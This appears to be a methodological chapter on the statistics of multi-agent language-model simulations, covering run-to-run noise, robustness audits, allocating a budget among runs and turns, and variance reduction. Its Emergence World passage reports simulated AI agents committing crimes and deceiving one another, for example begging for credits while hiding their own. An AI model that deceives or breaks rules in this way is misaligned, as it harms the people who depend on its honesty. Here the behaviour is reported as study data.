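In the earlier example, the invented prosperity scores had a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs. If ten parameter settings all had the same true average and each was run once, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 25 points on average. A researcher could easily invent an explanation for the "best" setting's score, even though the difference was due to chance. With 30 runs per setting, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages would be less than 5 points.

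Morris screening has the same problem because it averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their signs. With single runs, a choice that does nothing would appear to have an average effect of about 9 points. With 30 runs per setting, that apparent effect falls below 2 points.

Running each setting only once distorts Sobol indices. Suppose the choices and chance contribute equally to the variance. Chance then doubles the total variance, so all first-order indices are half as large as they would be without noise. The total indices are too high. A choice with no effect gets a total index of about 50%, because every new run also brings new random events, and the calculation counts their effects as interactions.

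Running each setting several times makes it possible to estimate the noise and subtract it. The measured variance between setting averages is the true variance plus σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between runs of the same setting and n is the number of runs per setting. For the prosperity scores, σ² is 67, so with five runs per setting the noise term is 67/5, or about 13. If the measured variance is 20, only about 7 of it reflects real differences between settings.

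Reporting the largest of several gaps adds another upward bias. Ye and colleagues had six pairs of history layouts for each model, and their summary gives the largest difference. If each layout had 30 runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, and layout had no effect, the largest gap would still average about 11 points, which is not far below the 14 points reported for Gemini.

### Treating the prompt as a condition

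A 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, expresses this dependence in the language of probability. It treats the output of a simulation as draws from

p(θ | E, c)

where θ (theta) describes the population, for example the share of agents that follow each strategy, E is the environment and c is the configuration of the prompt. The vertical bar means "given", so the draws describe the population only for that environment and that prompt.

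The paper illustrates this with a simple population of 25 agents whose true mix of strategies is known. The distance between the measured and true mixes fell from 0.21 after one turn to 0.008 after 100. With two strategies, a distance of 0.21 would mean measuring 71% cooperators when the truth is 50%. At a temperature of 3 instead of 1, the distance settled at 0.057, so the estimate became more precise with extra data but converged on the wrong value.

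The paper also recommends *simulation-based calibration*, a test that *OneFlowSBI* (2026) applies to a different kind of statistical model. The researchers draw a "true" parameter value at random, simulate data from it, and use the method to produce 399 estimates from those data. They record the rank of the true value among the estimates, from 0 to 399, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. If the method estimates uncertainty correctly, every rank is equally likely. If it is overconfident, the true value ranks near 0 or 399 too often.

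In the 25-agent population, the test statistic was between 5 and 10 at the right temperature and above 1,500 at the wrong one. Values above 16.92 count as failure, so the test can detect a wrong temperature, but only because the researchers know the true parameters. In a simulated race between AI companies, nobody knows the tendency to cooperate that the agents should reproduce.

Under the proposed standard, researchers should also report the whole distribution of outcomes, check whether different values of θ could produce the same data, and test *prior sensitivity*. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what the researcher assumes before seeing the data, and she tests sensitivity by repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors. In a game between language models, the assumptions are in the model's training and the prompt, so she changes the model and rewrites the prompt instead. This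 test is useful whether or not the output is really a posterior (a distribution that combines a prior with data).

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns that repeated sampling from a language model looks like Bayesian inference, so people can mistake the output for evidence from a coherent probabilistic model. Accurate predictions don't imply well-calibrated uncertainty. GPT-5.2's shift between 98% and 23% supports the warning, since a coherent model of a strategic player would hardly change its beliefs because of bullet points. The notation is still a useful reminder that every result depends on c.

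### Matching the claim to the checks

Ye and colleagues propose three levels of checks for simulations, with stricter checks for stronger claims. An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis and needs only enough testing to show that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A mechanism claim explains why an outcome occurs, so it also has to hold when researchers change the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and the environment. Claims about policies and interventions need the strictest checks, because readers may take them as predictions.

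In the AGI race, for instance, "runs with messages had higher prosperity scores" is a probe, "messages raise prosperity" is a mechanism claim, and "governments should set up a channel between AI companies" is a policy claim. Ye and colleagues exclude simulated companies and states from their formal scope, but their argument also applies here because the simulation prompts the same kinds of models.

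Ye and colleagues' checklist separates *design-level* changes, which alter the simulated system (the model, network or memory), from *representation-level* changes, which alter only how the prompt presents it. Researchers also decide whether each change corresponds to something meaningful in the social process under study. A change at either level may or may not be meaningful. For example, Ye and colleagues consider moral framing meaningful for cooperation, even though it is a representation-level change. They treat the share of active agents as a design-level change that should not decide whether an echo chamber exists.

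Before seeing the results, researchers write down the claim and how much change it can tolerate. The audit then ends in one of four verdicts:

- *Robust*: the claim survives every change tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
- *Scope-limited*: it holds only under some of the meaningful conditions.
- *Implementation-sensitive*: choices that should be irrelevant change the conclusion substantially.
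- *Inconclusive*: the tests were too few or too imprecise.

The claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably is implementation-sensitive because the bullet list affected the result. The echo chamber claim was judged scope-limited in May, because the share of interactions within a group crossed 50% as the network became more clustered, and inconclusive in October, because the researchers had not specified a criterion for an echo chamber. The October verdict is more convincing, and the change shows how much the verdict depends on setting the criterion in advance. For example, the 6-point effect of history layout does not undermine the claim that agents cooperate in most turns, but it could refute the claim that they cooperate in at least 95% of turns.

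Ye and colleagues agree with the objection that all empirical methods are sensitive to such choices, but they reply that other fields have developed ways to deal with the problem. Social scientists, for example, use multiverse analysis, in which they repeat an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and report all the results. The reply is convincing, although wording is harder to cover than most choices. A researcher can divide a payoff's range into steps but can't list every way to write a paragraph, and three layouts are a very small sample.

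Another objection is that simulations should only generate hypotheses, because even robust behaviour by language models is not human behaviour. Ye and colleagues accept that their audits can't replace comparison with people. A model that cooperates under every prompt would pass an audit of its cooperation even if people would not cooperate in the same situation. But researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies, and a result that changes with the prompt's layout isn't ready for comparison with people.

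Ye and colleagues argue that researchers don't have to test everything, in reply to the objection that full audits cost too much. A study used as a probe needs fewer checks than one that supports a policy claim. Researchers can start with the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, try a wide range of options for each, and include several model families before generalizing about "LLM agents". Some checks are also small, such as comparing three layouts in the ten-turn prisoner's dilemma, which took 90 runs, or about 1,800 model calls per model.

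Ye and colleagues write that researchers can't tell which choices matter without testing them, and few people would have guessed that a list could matter so much more than a table. It is therefore safer to screen many choices with a small test than to test thoroughly only the two or three that seem important. Ye and colleagues also ask researchers to report which choices they left untested, which requires no extra runs.

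## Dividing a fixed budget among runs, turns and settings

A budget of 600 turns pays for 200 runs of three turns, six runs of 100, or something in between. Short runs leave a bias because the game has not settled, and long runs are so few that chance has a large effect on the average. If a researcher estimates the long-run value of an outcome measure from the last turn of each run, the two errors combine as

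expected squared error = bias(T)² + variance(T)/n

where n runs of T turns have to fit the budget. In the two-state game, in which groups slowly stop cooperating, the bias is (2/3) × 0.97^T. The variance is p_T(1 − p_T), where p_T is the probability of cooperation in the last turn. The typical miss in the table is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Runs × turns | Squared bias | Variance/n | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
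|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 3 | 0.370 | 0.000 | 0.370 | 61 points |
| 60 × 10 | 0.242 | 0.002 | 0.244 | 49 points |
| 20 × 30 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 29 points |
| 8 × 75 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 19 points |
| 6 × 100 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 20 points |
| 2 × 300 | 0.000 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 33 points |

With three-turn runs, almost all of the error is bias, so running another 200 of them would barely reduce it. Eight runs of 75 turns are the best split, but the exact split matters little, and ten runs of 60 do almost as well (0.036). Even the best split typically misses by 19 points, so 600 turns are too few for this question. With 6,000 turns, the best split would be about 55 runs of 109 turns, which would typically miss by 7 points. Most of the extra turns should go into more runs rather than longer ones, because the bias shrinks exponentially as runs get longer.

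Measuring only the last turn also throws information away. Averaging a single 600-turn run after discarding its first 138 turns gives an expected squared error of 0.029, lower than any split in the table. This single-run average works only because the game keeps switching between its two states.

The best split changes if the question is about turn 3. Three-turn runs then have no bias, and 200 of them give a standard error of 1.7 points. Eight runs of 75 turns provide only eight observations of turn 3, so the standard error is 8.3 points.

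### When later turns cost more

So far every turn has cost the same. A language model usually rereads the whole history before each decision, however, so later turns cost more. Suppose the rules of the game take up 1,000 tokens and each completed turn adds 100. If the first turn costs one unit, turn t costs 1 + 0.1(t − 1), and a run of T turns costs

T + 0.05 × T(T − 1)

A run of 75 turns now uses about 350 units, so eight would use almost five times the 600-unit budget. The best split is now five runs of 40 turns, which has an expected squared error of 0.089 and a typical error of 30 points.

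*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for simulating economies with language models, has agents summarize their memories so that the prompt stops growing. This makes long runs practical, but a shorter memory can also change how the agents play, as it did in Liu and colleagues' games.

### Five societies over 15 days

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used its budget for long runs. It ran five simulated worlds for 15 days, each with ten agents living in a town with more than 40 locations. The agents had more than 120 tools, for actions ranging from writing a blog to burning down a building. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out or if the others voted to remove them. Four of the worlds each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The rules, roles and starting conditions were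 the same in all five.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose almost steadily to the end |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |

The last two crime totals come from Gizmodo. Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution, while GPT-5-mini's agents never voted. Claude's world also had the most confirmed cases of deception, mostly by agents who begged for credits while hiding the ones they had.

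Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and reported one representative run of each. They write that the general outcome was the same in every repetition, although the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. The published runs show that each outcome can happen, but what we can conclude about how often depends on how many runs "several" means. If Claude's agents survived in all of three runs and Grok's died out in all of three, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. With four runs each, it gives 0.03. Publishing one line of results for every run would have settled this without any additional runs.

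A long run doesn't prove that a society is stable either. If the risk of collapse is the same every day, a single run that survives 15 days is compatible with a risk of up to 18% per day.

The single run of the mixed world is weak evidence about causes. Grok's agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of their own and 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. They may be right, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. Of the three Gemini agents in that world, two committed 114 and 102 violations and the third committed three. Agents with the same model but different roles can evidently behave very differently, and the experiment tested only one assignment of models to roles.

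Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the first week may be enough to forecast the end, because the worlds had clearly diverged by then. If so, later studies could stop after seven days and use the rest of the budget for more runs, but the evidence is weak. Grok's agents were all dead within four days and GPT-5-mini's within a week, which left nothing to forecast in two of the five worlds. Of the other three, Claude's and Gemini's worlds carried on much as they had begun, but a linear extrapolation from the early crimes in the mixed world would have predicted far too many.

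If every run of a configuration ends the same way, as Akkil and colleagues report, a researcher can predict the outcome from the model's name alone, and a week of data adds nothing. A proper test of whether the first week predicts the outcome needs a configuration whose runs end differently. A researcher could run it 40 times, develop a forecasting rule from the first week of 20 runs, and check how well the rule predicts the outcomes of the other 20.

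### Two ways of choosing a horizon

Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, used a large pilot to choose their horizon. They simulated a factory in which driverless vehicles carry parts between machines. A language model rewrites the scheduling rules between batches of runs but isn't used during them, so they take little compute. The pilot consisted of 1,000 runs of 3,000 simulated minutes each, with the factory's score (from 0 to 100) recorded every minute. The average score rose sharply for 100 minutes, fluctuated between about 60 and 65 until minute 450, and changed only slowly after minute 500, so Li and Li chose a horizon of 500 minutes. By then, 90% of runs were within about 2 points of the average, so ten runs give a standard error of roughly 0.4 points.

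This is a good method, but the pilot tested only the initial scheduling rules, and the weaknesses of other rules can take longer to appear. At 500 minutes, a method based on mathematical optimization looked as good as methods that searched through combinations of simple rules. When Li and Li later extended the horizon to 3,000 minutes, the optimization method fell from the low 60s to 50, while the search methods stayed at about 63. A pilot should therefore include at least two conditions that the researcher expects to behave differently.

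Wei and colleagues did not have the budget for 1,000 long pilot runs. They tested horizons of 3 to 20 steps with populations of 100 to 10,000 agents, and weighed the stability of the main trends and the variety of the agents' behaviour against the cost. For a simulation of rebellions along China's Grand Canal, they chose 15 one-year steps and 2,000 agents, about 5% of whom respond in each step. For an experiment on how news spreads through an Indian village, they chose three steps and 200 agents, because the original field study had measured its results after three days.

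The village horizon is easy to defend because it matches the period in the question. The canal horizon is harder to defend because "stable trends" is a loose criterion, and a researcher who knows the history may stop tuning when the simulation resembles it. Larger populations don't replace runs. They average out the quirks of single agents, but all 2,000 agents live under the same government, so one unusual tax decision affects them all. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration five times.

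### Getting more precision from each run

Some techniques reduce the number of runs a comparison needs, but each works only under certain conditions.

Suppose a game includes random droughts. If the tariff runs happen to get more droughts than the baseline runs, the difference between their averages includes that bad luck. Giving both scenarios the same droughts removes it. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs of runs:

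variance = [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 × Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / M

Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two runs in a pair. Their covariance is positive if a run that does well in one scenario tends to have a partner that does well in the other. If both scenarios have the same variance and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, a fifth of the usual number of runs is enough. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some disease simulations.

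Paired runs must give the same event the same draw in both scenarios, and reusing the seed doesn't guarantee this. A seed fixes a sequence of numbers, which the program uses in order. If the tariff scenario needs one extra draw in year one, every later event gets the number meant for the event after it. Buffalo and colleagues solve this by calculating each draw from the seed and the name of the event, such as "drought, year 3", so the order of draws doesn't matter. They also suggest testing the method with a placebo scenario that makes extra draws but changes nothing else, which should reproduce the baseline exactly.

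Games between language models usually fail that test. Huynh and colleagues found that providers may accept a seed without reproducing the text. Even on fully reproducible software, shared seeds would pair the runs poorly. The tariff scenario has a different prompt, which changes the model's probabilities, and once one answer is a word longer than its partner, the remaining random draws apply to different words. After the first different decision, the two runs also have different histories.

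Sharing the droughts still helps, but it reduces only the part of the variance that comes from droughts. *Cord* (2026) splits each result into its average for a given set of shared draws, m(u), and everything else, and shows that sharing reduces the variance of a difference by 2 × Var(m(u)). For prosperity scores with a variance of 67, of which 13 comes from random events and 54 from the models' text, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 134. Sharing the events removes 26 of that, which saves about 19% of the runs. Sharing would save no runs in the AGI race, which has no random events.

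Researchers who run open models themselves can also use the same random draws to select tokens across the models they compare. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that this reduces the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. But every model gets the same benchmark questions, whereas models in a game soon face different situations. Branching avoids part of this problem. Wei and colleagues save the complete state of a run and continue it under several policies, so the branches share everything up to that point. This method suits questions about a policy's effects after the branch point. It requires many saved states, because all branches from a single state depend on the same past.

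Swapping seats uses even less of the budget. If moving first helps, each pair of models plays two games and trades places between them, so the advantage cancels in the average. In the AGI race, four rotations let every model play every company once. Rotation works only when the research question doesn't depend on which model has which seat. It suits a study of whether Claude behaves differently from Gemini, but not one of how Claude behaves when it plays Anthropic.

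Another technique subtracts measurable luck from each result. The researcher chooses a *control variate*, a quantity w that she observes in every run and whose true average ω she knows. She replaces each result v with v − c(w − ω), where c is a constant. The expected result stays the same, and with the best choice of c the variance falls to (1 − r²) times its old value, where r is the correlation between v and w. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the number of runs needed for the same precision by about half.

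Poker researchers have taken this idea furthest. Their method, AIVAT, adjusts the result for every card dealt and every decision by a player whose strategy is known. Each time, it subtracts the difference between the estimated value of what happened and the average over everything that could have happened. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a threefold reduction in the standard deviation, so the same precision takes a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a 68% reduction for a simple poker program playing against itself.

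AIVAT needs the probability of each action a player could have taken. With an open model that answers immediately from a fixed list of moves, a researcher can read these probabilities directly. If the model reasons first, its choice depends on the reasoning it wrote, so the researcher would have to average over all the reasoning it could have written. Without the players' probabilities, AIVAT can correct only for chance events, which gives a smaller gain. In three types of poker, this weaker version reduced the standard deviation by 62%, 23% and 18%.

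The formula that estimates values must also be fixed before anyone sees the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tuned the formula on 10,000 real poker hands to make the variance as small as possible. The corrected results showed every player at the table winning at about 20 times the rate that players consider immense, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other formulas, they could "prove" both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. In a legitimate use, giving less weight to uncertain estimates reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, at the risk of some bias.

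Researchers can also assign more runs where they are most useful. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points in one scenario and 15 in another. With 40 runs of each, the difference between their means has a standard error of 2.5 points. With 20 runs of the first and 60 of the second, the standard error falls to 2.2, which would take 100 runs if they were split equally. The pilot has to be large enough to distinguish the two standard deviations. If the aim is to find the best of many options, it makes sense to drop the worst ones early, but the winner's score is then too high on average, because luck helped it win. Scoring the finalists on a fresh set of runs corrects this. Li and Li selected scheduling rules on ten runs per candidate and then compared the winner with its rivals on 100 new matched seeds, where it came out ahead every time.

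Finally, a cheaper model can screen design choices before an expensive one plays the main runs. This assumes that both models respond to the same choices, which is often false. The bullet list that greatly changed GPT-5.2's play hardly affected DeepSeek's. In the canal simulation, the small model Qwen3-8B produced more rebellions than the other models and a different pattern over time. A cheap model can suggest which choices to test first, but a choice that has no effect on it may still matter for the expensive one. Researchers should repeat a few of the screened settings with the main model before trusting the ranking.

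### A plan for four scenarios

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any of the three shocks in the AGI race changes the long-run prosperity score by at least 5 points compared with the baseline. She first writes down this question and her outcome measure, the average score over turns 26 to 30 if the pilot confirms that horizon. The pilot results below are invented.

She begins with 20 baseline runs of at least 40 turns. Ten start with a history of cooperation between the companies and ten with a history of conflict. The gap between the two groups is 24 points in the first turn and halves about every seven turns, so it should be less than 2 points by turns 26 to 30. With ten runs per group, the margin of error is almost 8 points, which is too large to measure such a small gap directly, so she will check it again in the main study.

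The standard deviation between runs is 8.2 points, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take 43 runs per scenario for a single comparison, or 57 with a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. The baseline should get more runs than the other scenarios because it appears in every comparison. With 80 baseline runs and 48 runs of each shock, every comparison is as precise as with 60 runs in all four scenarios, and the total is 16 runs lower.

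In each scenario, half the runs start from cooperation and half from conflict, and the four models rotate through the four companies. Each of the eight resulting combinations gets ten baseline runs and six runs of every shock. If the two starting positions still give different scores in turns 26 to 30, the game has not settled and she has to report the results separately for each start. This check matters most for the shocks, which the pilot did not cover.

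To keep the endgame out of her measurements, she tells the agents that the game lasts at least 30 turns and has an 80% chance of continuing after each turn from the 30th on. This makes the average run 34 turns long.

The standard deviation was estimated from only 20 runs, so the true value could be anywhere from about 6 to 12. Halfway through the main study, she therefore recalculates the estimate without looking at which scenario is ahead, and adjusts the number of runs.

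For the sensitivity subset, she lists eight design choices, such as prompt layout, score weights, memory length and company order. A cheaper model plays the baseline and the tariff scenario under 16 combinations of these choices, with five runs each. She then takes the four choices that seem to matter most and has the main models play both scenarios under eight combinations of them, with ten runs each. In both steps, she selects the combinations so that each option for one choice appears equally often with each option for every other choice. The second step measures the average effect of the tariffs across all eight combinations to within 2.6 points. It can reliably detect a single choice's influence on that effect only if the choice changes it by about 7 points or more.

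| Stage | Runs | Average turns per run | Total turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 | 44 | 880 |
| Screening with a cheaper model | 160 | 34 | 5,440 |
| Main study | 224 | 34 | 7,616 |
| Sensitivity subset | 160 | 34 | 5,440 |

With four companies and three juries, each turn takes roughly 20 model calls, so the three stages with the main models need about 280,000 calls. A researcher who can make only a tenth of those calls should ask a narrower question instead of spreading a few runs across every condition. Twelve runs each of the baseline and one shock, about 800 turns in total, are enough to detect a difference of 10 points under one parameter setting. Her claim should be limited to that setting.

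When she publishes, she lists the result of every run, including the pilot and any runs that crashed, so readers can see whether the scores form one cluster or two. She plots each starting position's average score by turn and gives the three differences from the baseline with their confidence intervals. She also publishes the full prompts, the exact model versions and the dates of the runs, because providers change and retire models. If the plan changed, she explains when and why, and she names the design choices she never tested.
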